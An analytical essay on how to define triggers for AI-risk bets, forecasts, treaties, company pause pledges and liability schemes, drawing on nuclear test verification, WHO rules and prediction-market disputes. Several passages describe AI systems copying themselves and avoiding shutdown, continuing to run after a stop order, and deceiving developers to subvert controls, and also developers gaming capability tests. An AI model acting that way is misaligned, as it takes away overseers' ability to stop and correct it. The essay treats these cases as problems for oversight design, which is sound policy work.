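- If either man dies, his heirs take over, although Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 of value.

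The second rule is especially useful because it bases the result on appearances, which prevents an argument that nobody could settle. The provision for a third-party decider is weaker, because both men must approve the person and the terms give no way to choose one if they cannot agree.

The terms also include several sentences on which causes count. Caplan would win, for example, if somebody deliberately ended the world with an AI they controlled. But the cause makes no difference to any payment, because no one would be alive to pay or receive the $200 after the world ended. Caplan noted that he would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he could never collect.

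The economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that the bet was really a loan. The arithmetic supports him. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a yearly return of 5.5% after inflation. A safe bond that paid 2% would give Caplan about $129 in 2030, while the bet gives him $200 if the world survives. Both are worthless if it doesn't. He should therefore prefer the bet whatever he thinks of AI, provided that he expects Yudkowsky to pay. Yudkowsky should prefer any loan with a lower interest rate, because he wouldn't have to repay that after the end of the world either. Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet on interest rates.

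The stated odds are therefore weak evidence of either man's beliefs. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. Caplan's record of winning bets had impressed him, and he was half-jokingly trying to use it to humanity's advantage. The bet still put two public figures on record, which Sumner accepted as a good reason for making it.

The same design would be hard to use for large sums. A catastrophe bond keeps the money in trust, so neither side has to rely on the other's honesty. In this bet, the pessimist has to be free to spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, which leaves the optimist with an unsecured promise. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how devoted he was to the idea of AI doom.

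Another commenter described a bet that avoids some of this. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI but the world is not destroyed. The winner would be alive to collect. Ignoring interest, the commenter breaks even if that outcome has a 1% chance. This bet is about whether such an AI would be fatal, whereas Caplan's also depends on whether anyone will build one by 2030.

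### Looking for earlier indicators

Forecasters can also ask about an earlier event that would change people's minds, instead of asking about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues searched systematically for such events with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, debated and proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80.

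For each candidate event, participants estimated how likely it was and what they would believe about existential catastrophe if the event did or did not happen. The researchers then calculated how much the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a worried person and a sceptic. The best indicator was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, it was expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

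The number is small partly because a consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a worried person puts catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, they will move to 30% and 1.8%; if it doesn't, to 10% and 0.2%. The gap between them, now 19 points, will become either 28.2 or 9.8, which also averages 19.

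An indicator can be expected to narrow the gap between the worried person and the sceptic only if they disagree about how likely it is, or if one outcome would make the sceptic the more worried. Suppose the worried person gives the capability an 80% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 23% if it appeared and 8% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 3% or 0.5%. Weighted by each person's own probabilities, these forecasts still average 20% and 1%, a gap of 19 points. The gap would grow to 20 points if the capability appeared and shrink to 7.5 if it didn't, so an observer who considered both outcomes equally likely would expect a gap of 13.75 points. But Rosenberg and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament had often agreed about short-term developments, so there were few large disagreements of this kind.

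The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary that if a single question could be expected to greatly reduce the disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The worried participants ranked questions about AI alignment research highly, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power. Both groups would learn a lot from finding out whether their peers had changed their minds, but a trigger based on that would only measure opinion about the danger.

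By the end, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers had chosen both groups for their strong disagreement, so the result does not show that typical forecasters are equally hard to persuade.

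The institute has since tried to connect indicators in "conditional trees", which show how the chance of catastrophe changes after each event. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* applies some of these indicators to the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. That chance stood at 66% if an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and at 4% if the response is not insufficient. Only two people had traded, so the prices are weak evidence. But the example shows a problem with the method, because the indicator that appears most informative depends on the word "insufficient", which the two sides would interpret differently.

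The 2026 survey used the speed of AI progress as an indicator. In a scenario where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure was 5%. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Progress by 2030 would therefore shift experts' estimates considerably, but the experts' medians don't show whether they and sceptics would move closer together.

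Earlier indicators also have near misses. The survey included a question on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50%. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had expected strong government action could reasonably feel vindicated but would get no credit.

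### Who decides the remaining cases

No wording covers every case, so someone has to rule on the cases it misses. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. They follow the written criteria wherever possible, even if the question's author meant something else. If they cannot establish what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the wording does not fit them, they annul the question. They can replace a source that has disappeared with an equivalent, unless the question forbids this. They can also correct a mistaken resolution.

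Cancelling a question is reasonable when the only consequence is a missing score. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Cancelling is harder under a bond or a treaty, because one side holds the money or keeps its laboratories running while the question is void. A contract that allows cancellation must therefore specify who gets the money.

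For its most important questions, Metaculus appoints a resolution council, a person or group named in the criteria who must choose the answer that fits best. The parties can see the names before they commit. Over a long period, though, a member might die or join an AI company. Metaculus may then choose a replacement, so the parties are also trusting whoever runs the platform at the time.

AI models could do some of the work of writing and resolving questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 forecast questions and later resolve them, with a different model breaking ties among three agents. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. In two of these, the agents answered questions they should have annulled. This is good accuracy for ordinary questions with published answers. A question about AI catastrophe would be harder to resolve, and the developer of the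 model that decides it might be a party to the dispute.

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, settles contested cases by vote. A user proposes a result and posts a bond, and others have a short time to challenge it. After a second challenge, holders of a token called UMA vote on the result, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the holder has committed. The holders can also have bets on the market they are judging. If the tokens needed to win a vote cost less than the bets that depend on it are worth, buying the vote can be profitable.

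In March 2025 a vote of this kind resolved a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The result was Yes, although the two countries had signed nothing. Traders accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over a much larger sum in June 2026. The question was whether an interim agreement with Iran met the bet's requirement for "permanent" peace. The drafters could have foreseen this problem, since wars often end with provisional agreements. They could have required a signed document with no expiry date, or a ceasefire that had lasted 90 days. An AI treaty that depended on a "permanent" halt to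 some kind of research would invite the same dispute.

A narrower source does not always prevent disputes. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on whether wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, would show activity by the end of the year. The rules identify the wallets using labels from a single company, Arkham. By early December, traders had challenged two proposed Yes results. Anyone can see the transactions on a public ledger, but labelling a wallet as Nakamoto's is one firm's judgement, much like the places that PCS named in Kansas.

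The credit market has more experience with appointing people to decide whether an event has happened. A credit default swap pays out when a company, government or other borrower defaults. Committees set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) decide whether a default has happened, and their ruling applies to the whole market. A full committee has 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling on a default needs 80% of the votes. If neither side reaches that level, outside reviewers decide. In June 2022 a committee ruled that Russia had triggered its swaps by leaving out $1.9 million of interest when it repaid a bond late.

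| Decider | Who rules | Possible stake in the result | What happens in an unclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Metaculus administrators | The platform's reputation | They can cancel the question |
| Resolution council | People named in the question | Depends on the members | They choose the closest answer |
| AI panel | Several models | The developer may be a party | Another model breaks the tie |
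| Token vote | Holders of UMA | They may have bet on the market | The holders vote |
| ISDA committee | Banks and investors | They trade the swaps | Outside reviewers decide |

Members of the ISDA committees have money at stake in their rulings, but the same firms buy protection on some borrowers and sell it on others, so they all benefit from consistent rulings. The high voting threshold also stops a narrow majority from ruling in its own interest, and the members' votes are public. AI contracts would lack this balance, because developers would nearly always be on the side that has to pay or stop. A committee for AI could borrow the 80% rule and the outside reviewers, but its members should have no position in the contract.

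### Tampering and pressure

An honest decider can still reach the wrong result if someone tampers with the source. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025 the institute said that someone had made an unauthorized edit to the map. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad at about the time a market on the town was resolving, and the institute removed it by the next day. A rule that used the map as it stood 48 hours after the deadline would have excluded the edit.

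Gamblers can also pressure the person who writes the source. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. More than $14 million in bets depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Fabian wrote that people who stood to lose had asked him to change his report to say that only interceptor fragments had fallen. He wrote that some had also threatened to kill him.

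The question about 1,000 deaths blamed on AI could resolve on a single news article, which would expose its reporter to threats and bribes if the stakes were real. Outside evaluators would face the same risk. METR has only six people inside Anthropic, and a trigger worth a billion dollars would give many people a reason to threaten or bribe them. Drafters can reduce the reward for doing so by requiring two independent sources, waiting a few days before using a published finding, and making payments gradual so that no single sentence decides the whole payment. They can also have evaluators publish under the organization's name, so that angry losers do not know who made the finding.

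## Thresholds in treaties and commitments to stop

Polymarket can carry out a contested ruling because bettors have already paid in their stakes, but no one holds a similar deposit from the parties to a treaty. If the United States decided that China had broken an agreed limit on AI, the United States could protest, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but it could not get a court to close a Chinese laboratory. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states consent, and enforcement of its judgments falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A treaty trigger therefore has to be one that even a party that would rather not act will accept has been met.

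Each government also holds most of the evidence about its own laboratories. A bond pays for damage, so the parties can wait for someone to count it, but a duty to stop training a dangerous system does little good if it starts only after the system has killed people. Drafters of such a duty therefore cannot use a death count, even though it is the measure that AI developers can least easily influence. They need a quantity that gives early warning and that a rival can check from a distance.

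### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on such a quantity for nuclear weapons. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had carried out many larger tests in the 1960s, so the limit restricted the warheads they could develop. Neither ratified the treaty for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit.

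American scientists had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from distant earthquake stations. An underground explosion sends out P waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Seismologists measured how far these waves moved the ground, corrected for distance and expressed the result on a logarithmic scale as a magnitude. They then worked backwards to the yield with a formula of this form:

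magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that researchers derived this relationship empirically. The United States had declassified the yields of enough of its own explosions for researchers to fit the formula accurately for the Nevada test site.

However, the constant a depends on the geology. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, sits on older and more stable rock that transmits them better. An explosion there registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada. If b is 0.75, a typical value, the Nevada formula would overstate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9. It would put a legal test of 150 kilotons at about 440 kilotons, and a test of 51 kilotons would appear to reach the limit.

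The accusation of cheating therefore depended largely on the size of one correction. With the full 0.35, a signal that would indicate 440 kilotons in Nevada indicated 150 in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Union had complied. With a correction of only 0.2, the same signal indicated about 240 kilotons, a plain violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any such correction "at best an educated guess". It also argued that tests in one area share the same bias, so they can be compared with each other very accurately, and that the pattern of tests near the Shagan River strongly suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the limit. Such comparisons are accurate, but they only give the ratio of one yield to another, so they cannot show that any explosion exceeded 150 kilotons until somebody knows the yield of at least one.

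Even a perfect correction would have left random errors. Suppose that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield. A country that tests ten times at 140 kilotons stays under the 150-kiloton threshold every time, but three or four of the estimates should come out above it, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If any single estimate above the threshold counts as a violation, countries that comply with the treaty will be accused of breaking it.

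The two governments reduced the dispute by measuring explosions on site. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, each let the other's scientists make hydrodynamic measurements at its test site. For these, a team lowers a cable into the ground close to the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The calculation requires knowledge of the rock near the bomb but not of the mantle. One well-measured explosion also provides the calibration that seismic estimates of other tests in the same area had lacked.

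The parties agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to FAS. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the ratification to the success of the experiments. The experiments surely helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and governments that trust each other more will accept a measurement they would once have contested.

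Under the new rules, the extra monitoring applied to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. The testing country announced the planned yield itself, so it could have kept inspectors away by announcing 49 kilotons. But to break the treaty, it would then have had to exceed the announced yield threefold, which is hard to hide from calibrated seismic stations. Starting inspections well below the threshold allows for errors in the measurement that triggers them.

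The two sides agreed on those protocols almost 16 years after signing the treaty. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by having each side measure a known case on the other's territory before any limit takes effect.

### One case, or a committee's judgement

Under WHO's International Health Regulations, a government must report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. Because one case is enough, the trigger needs hardly any measurement, and nobody can argue that an outbreak is too small to report. The parties can still disagree about a diagnosis, but a laboratory test can usually settle that.

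A list covers only the dangers its drafters already know. COVID-19 was a new disease in December 2019, so it was not on the regulations' list. A government must notify WHO of an unlisted event if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread across borders, and it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Applying these criteria takes judgement, and the government that applies them may itself lose tourists and exports.

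Declaring an international emergency takes more judgement still. No fixed number of cases or deaths triggers the declaration. WHO's director-general decides after hearing from a committee of experts. The committee was divided over COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later, after it met again. A committee can respond to a disease that no one foresaw, but a government that dislikes the decision can always say that other experts would have advised differently.

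The two procedures suit different consequences, just as low thresholds suit incident reports and high ones suit payouts. A mistaken notification does little harm, but mistakenly declaring an emergency can disrupt trade around the world. An AI treaty could divide its duties the same way. It could list a few events that a government must always report, and set a slower procedure that requires more evidence for ordering a halt.

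Gomez and colleagues modelled part of their escalation framework on the WHO list. They give three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and the resulting harm. The last condition would often hold between two rival states. For example, an American developer might know that somebody had stolen its model, while only the Chinese government knew of an attack that used it. Current law rarely provides for action before harm. In their reading of California's SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls is the only type of incident that doesn't require confirmed harm.

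Governments also need a reason to report their own failures. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. An AI treaty could similarly make concealing an incident a breach in itself, without treating prompt notification as an admission of a breach.

### Four triggers that could fire before harm

Four kinds of trigger could start a duty before anyone is hurt.

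| Trigger | Who could measure it | How a party could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Data-centre operators and inspectors, or rivals who watch electricity use | Split the training into parts, or copy abilities from a larger model |
| Finding of a dangerous capability | Developers, outside evaluators and government testers | Test weakly, late or many times, or not at all |
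| Theft of model weights | The developer, the thief and intelligence agencies | Keep quiet, or publish the weights |
| Loss of control | Whoever holds the system's logs | Call it a malfunction, or never order the system to stop |

A compute limit looks most like the 150-kiloton threshold, since it sets a number for a physical process. The quantity is the total count of arithmetic operations in a training run:

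operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose a treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 58 days. An inspector with access to the cluster's records could check whether a run had exceeded the limit. A rival without access would see only a large building and its power supply, and would have to infer how much computation had been done.

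This inference could go wrong in the same way as the seismic one. If American analysts estimated electricity use per operation from American chips, and Chinese chips needed twice as much, a legal Chinese run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would look like an illegal run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The same remedy could apply, with each side measuring one run of known size on the other's hardware. Electricity has a further weakness that P waves did not, because data centres also draw power to answer users' questions, and from outside this can resemble training.

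A fixed amount of compute produces more capability as training methods improve, whereas a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve two years after signing what took 9 × 10²⁶ at signing. The treaty would need a schedule for lowering the limit, or a body with the power to lower it, and the parties would argue over how fast methods were improving.

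A developer can also gain abilities with far less compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on the recent talks between China and the United States, mentions that American institutions accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on 8 September 2026. A limit that counts only the operations in the final training run would miss distillation. Drafters could add the compute used to train the larger model, but when the companies are in different countries, neither government has the full records.

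A threshold based on a model's capabilities measures the danger more directly. A treaty might require a halt if a model completes at least half of a set of tasks that would help someone build a biological weapon. Such a threshold is unreliable when the test set is small. On 20 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45% has a 41% chance of completing ten or more and causing a false halt. On 100 tasks, its chance of completing at least half falls to about 18%.

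Repeated tests favour a developer that can choose which score to submit. Suppose the model's true success rate is 55%, which is high enough that the developer should stop. The model still has a 25% chance of completing fewer than ten of 20 tasks, which would let the developer continue. If the developer could run the test five times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, its chance of continuing would rise to 76%. The treaty should therefore fix the number of attempts, count every attempt, and specify how much effort testers put into getting the model's best performance.

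A harder problem is that if training may continue until somebody finds a dangerous capability, a developer can keep training by not looking for one. The parties can instead agree that training may not go beyond a set point until a named tester has reported a score below the threshold. Without a result, the developer then has to stop, whereas under the first rule its rivals would have no grounds for complaint. This protects against weak or late testing, but it also lets a slow or hostile tester hold up a harmless model, so the tester needs a deadline and the developer needs a second tester to appeal to.

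States face a problem with stolen weights that insurers do not, because the thief may be another party to the treaty. A government that reports a theft reveals to the thief that it has noticed, and perhaps how, so it may prefer to say nothing and keep watching. A treaty could allow it to notify a neutral office that records the time of the report and informs the other parties after 30 days. This would keep the evidence reliable, but the danger might grow during the delay. It would not help when a company publishes its weights deliberately. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described powerful open Chinese models as systems "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world".

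The main difficulty with loss of control is defining it. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British institute, of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, about ten a day. A treaty that required a halt after each incident would amount to a permanent ban, but a halt required only after AI systems had escaped for good would come too late. A usable trigger lies between these, such as a system still running 24 hours after its operator ordered it to stop. The order and the later activity would both leave records. An operator could avoid the trigger by never giving the order, so the treaty would also have to list events that require the operator to give one, such as the discovery of an unauthorized copy.

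A duty to halt also needs a rule for when it ends. Otherwise the party that stopped must either ask its rival's permission to resume or decide for itself that the danger is over. Gomez and colleagues assess the reversibility of harm in four steps: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society. A treaty could let work resume once an inspector confirms containment and restored control. The treaty should not require society to recover first, because the parties could dispute that for decades.

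### What the United States and China have defined

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun with a much lighter commitment. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported in September that the United States was proposing a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. After that month's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

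*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two official texts that differ even in the name of their subject. The American text covers "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text covers "AI incidents". Many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans, so a government that wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could say that its model was not superintelligent. The difference may never matter, because the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, and the Trump administration treats it as a synonym for AI.

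Of the nine parts of a trigger, the published texts specify little beyond a kind of event and a consequence. They give no threshold, no deadline for a call, no source, no decider and no fallback. According to Huxiu, the open questions include who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security and whether one side alone can set the level for notification. China insists on reciprocity for that reason.

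Later statements have added topics but no definitions. Brown reported that Bessent told Axios the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological threats. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which he spoke of alerts about "serious incidents" and of exchanging good practices for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that he gave no start date or details of how the alerts would work.

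A reported near miss shows how much the missing definitions matter. Huxiu retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

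The United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. This would not count as an incident if the definition required harm. If the definition required only a threat to national security, the United States would have had to tell China what happened, but American officials held the evidence and had good reason to keep it secret. A list of events could settle in advance whether such a case counts. For instance, it could require a call whenever a false output from an AI system leads one country's forces to start an operation against the other's ships, aircraft or territory.

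The vagueness lets officials use a channel for something nobody predicted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and a habit can start without exact terms. But when calls are optional, silence carries no information. If an AI agent attacked Chinese banks and Washington did not call, Beijing could not tell whether the Americans knew nothing, had judged the attack too small or had launched it.

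When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also discussed military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes their agreement in two ways in the same interview. He says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions". An automated system that shoots down one drone would violate the first version but probably not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and the two countries to coordinate on its risks, but doesn't mention the military understanding or the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has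 explained how the understanding will work.

"Involved" is the weakest word in Bessent's version. The strike on the school in Minab would comply if Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision, and the operation against the cargo ship would comply whether or not the senior analyst had spoken up. A testable rule might require a named officer to review the underlying evidence for each target and record how long the review took. But neither country could check the other's records in wartime, and each would expect the other to keep them secret. For now the understanding states a shared principle, which has some diplomatic value, but neither side could prove that the other had broken it.

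### Promises that companies judge themselves

AI companies can adopt stopping rules without waiting for governments. A company might promise to pause training or hold back a model if tests find a dangerous capability before adequate safeguards are ready. The company chooses the capability, runs or commissions the test, decides whether the safeguards are adequate and can rewrite the policy, so the trigger has no source outside the company's control. The rule can still guide employees and show outsiders what the company considers dangerous.

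In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping but removes little of the danger. Suppose five companies are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If one of them pauses, the risk falls by at most a fifth, and by less if its customers and researchers move to the other four and speed them up. A cautious company would also lose the chance to study the most capable systems and to influence how others use them.

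Critics can answer that the company could have foreseen competition when it made the promise, and that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when the company has strong reasons to continue. If a company can withdraw its commitment as the threshold approaches, nobody should have relied on it. Withdrawal also means that staff and regulators of other companies can no longer cite the commitment as an example to follow. The arithmetic about five companies does not answer this objection, because it concerns whether pausing alone is wise. A company that doubts the wisdom of pausing alone can decline to make the promise, or state at the start what its rivals must do for the promise to bind.

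A company might promise to pause if the other leading developers do the same within 60 days. The declarations of 1976 are an encouraging precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to respect the 150-kiloton limit for years without a ratified treaty. But only two countries were involved, and each had seismic stations that would have detected a very large violation. There are more AI companies, and they cannot see one another's training runs. A conditional pause would therefore need an outside body to confirm that the others had stopped, and a fallback in case a new competitor emerged that had made no promise.

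The US government has so far left most of the judgement to the companies. Asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, Bessent said, "Well, then they should slow down." Brown reported that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although it reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. Bessent did not say whose concerns would count or how serious those concerns would have to be.

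A company that wants outsiders to trust its threshold can give up some control over it without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It can let an embedded evaluator decide whether a model has met the threshold, and it can bar itself from weakening the policy for a year after any test that comes close. The second step does not constrain the company while the danger is remote. A company that refuses it keeps the option of changing the rule after it sees the result.

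## Thresholds in liability law and insurance

A legislature can have an official, rather than the company, decide whether an event met the criteria. Two US laws do this for disasters that private insurers have been reluctant to cover alone: the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) for terrorist attacks. Under both, certain legal protections or federal payments become available only after a federal body declares that the event qualifies.

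### Why Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

People harmed by a nuclear accident in the United States may have to prove in court that the plant's operator was negligent. They don't have to prove this if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Defendants then also cannot argue that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims have longer to sue. Victims must still prove the injury, its cost and its link to the accident.

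The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets two tests, and an accident must pass both. Doses are in rem, a unit of radiation exposure.

| Test | Any one of these findings is enough |
|---|---|
| Substantial release | Somebody outside the plant could have received more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 to the skin |
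| | Radiation above set levels contaminated at least 100 square metres outside the plant |
| Substantial damage | Five people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material |
| | One person suffered $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffered $5 million |
| | At least 50 people each suffered $5,000 of damage, and the total was at least $1 million |

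On 28 March 1979, an accident wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the governor advised some residents within five miles to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) found that the accident did not meet the release test. To avoid underestimating the doses, the Commission's staff imagined a person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest. Even that person's doses would have had to be 4 to 25 times higher to meet the thresholds. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than half a percent of the whole-body threshold. Lawyers for the residents said a child who stayed downwind at the plant's boundary for all 43 days of iodine releases could have reached the thyroid threshold. The Commission rejected this scenario as unrealistic.

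It made no finding on damage, because residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which could take years of litigation to measure. But by 2000, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, 14 times the threshold for total damage, and most of the money was for the evacuation. The 1968 rule's drafters had thought an accident was extremely unlikely to cause substantial damage without a substantial release, but at Three Mile Island the fear of a release was enough to cause it. The trigger worked if the law was meant for people injured by radiation, but if it was meant for anyone who lost money because of a nuclear accident, the trigger missed an event it should have covered, as triggers that require several conditions at once tend to do.

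The Commission also claimed wide discretion over its own numbers, treating them as a guide to what "substantial" means. It suggested that realistic estimates in the "tens of rems" would meet the test, so a dose of 15 rem might count although the threshold in the table is 20. The result at Three Mile Island was too clear for this to matter, but in a closer case both sides would have reason to dispute a threshold that had seemed fixed. The rule could allow for errors in dose estimates by stating in advance which end of the estimated range counts.

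Congress barred courts from reviewing the finding so that victims would get a quick answer, but the Commission did not give one until almost 13 months after the accident. Under the regulations, an event does not qualify if the Commission makes no declaration within 90 days of a public notice, but it can extend that period.

An attempt to change the criteria took much longer and failed. The campaign group Public Citizen asked for a broader definition in July 1979. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed three alternatives, two of which replaced dollar damage with facts that are easier to count, such as the number of people evacuated. It withdrew all three in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), partly because the Act itself requires both a substantial release and substantial damage. The Commission also now thought experts could estimate monetary losses in time.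 Public Citizen responded with *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). The dollar thresholds have not changed since 1968.

### The bombing that the Treasury did not certify

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites an estimate that nearly $16 billion of building projects stalled or collapsed for lack of cover. Congress responded in 2002 with TRIA, which makes insurers offer terrorism cover and has the government share large losses. Before it pays, the Treasury Secretary has to certify an "act of terrorism". The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015) lists the criteria:

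- The act was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
- It caused damage in the United States, or to certain aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises abroad.
- One or more individuals committed it to coerce the American public or government.
- It caused more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses.

The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security but cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it. The law does not define "losses", so it is unclear whether the $5 million includes only claims insurers have paid or also money they have set aside for later claims.

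HSToday reported that, as of February 2020, the Treasury had never certified an act of terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The sponsor of a 2026 bill to extend the Act's programme says the programme has never had a claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressman Flood Highlights Advancement of Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Program Reauthorization*.

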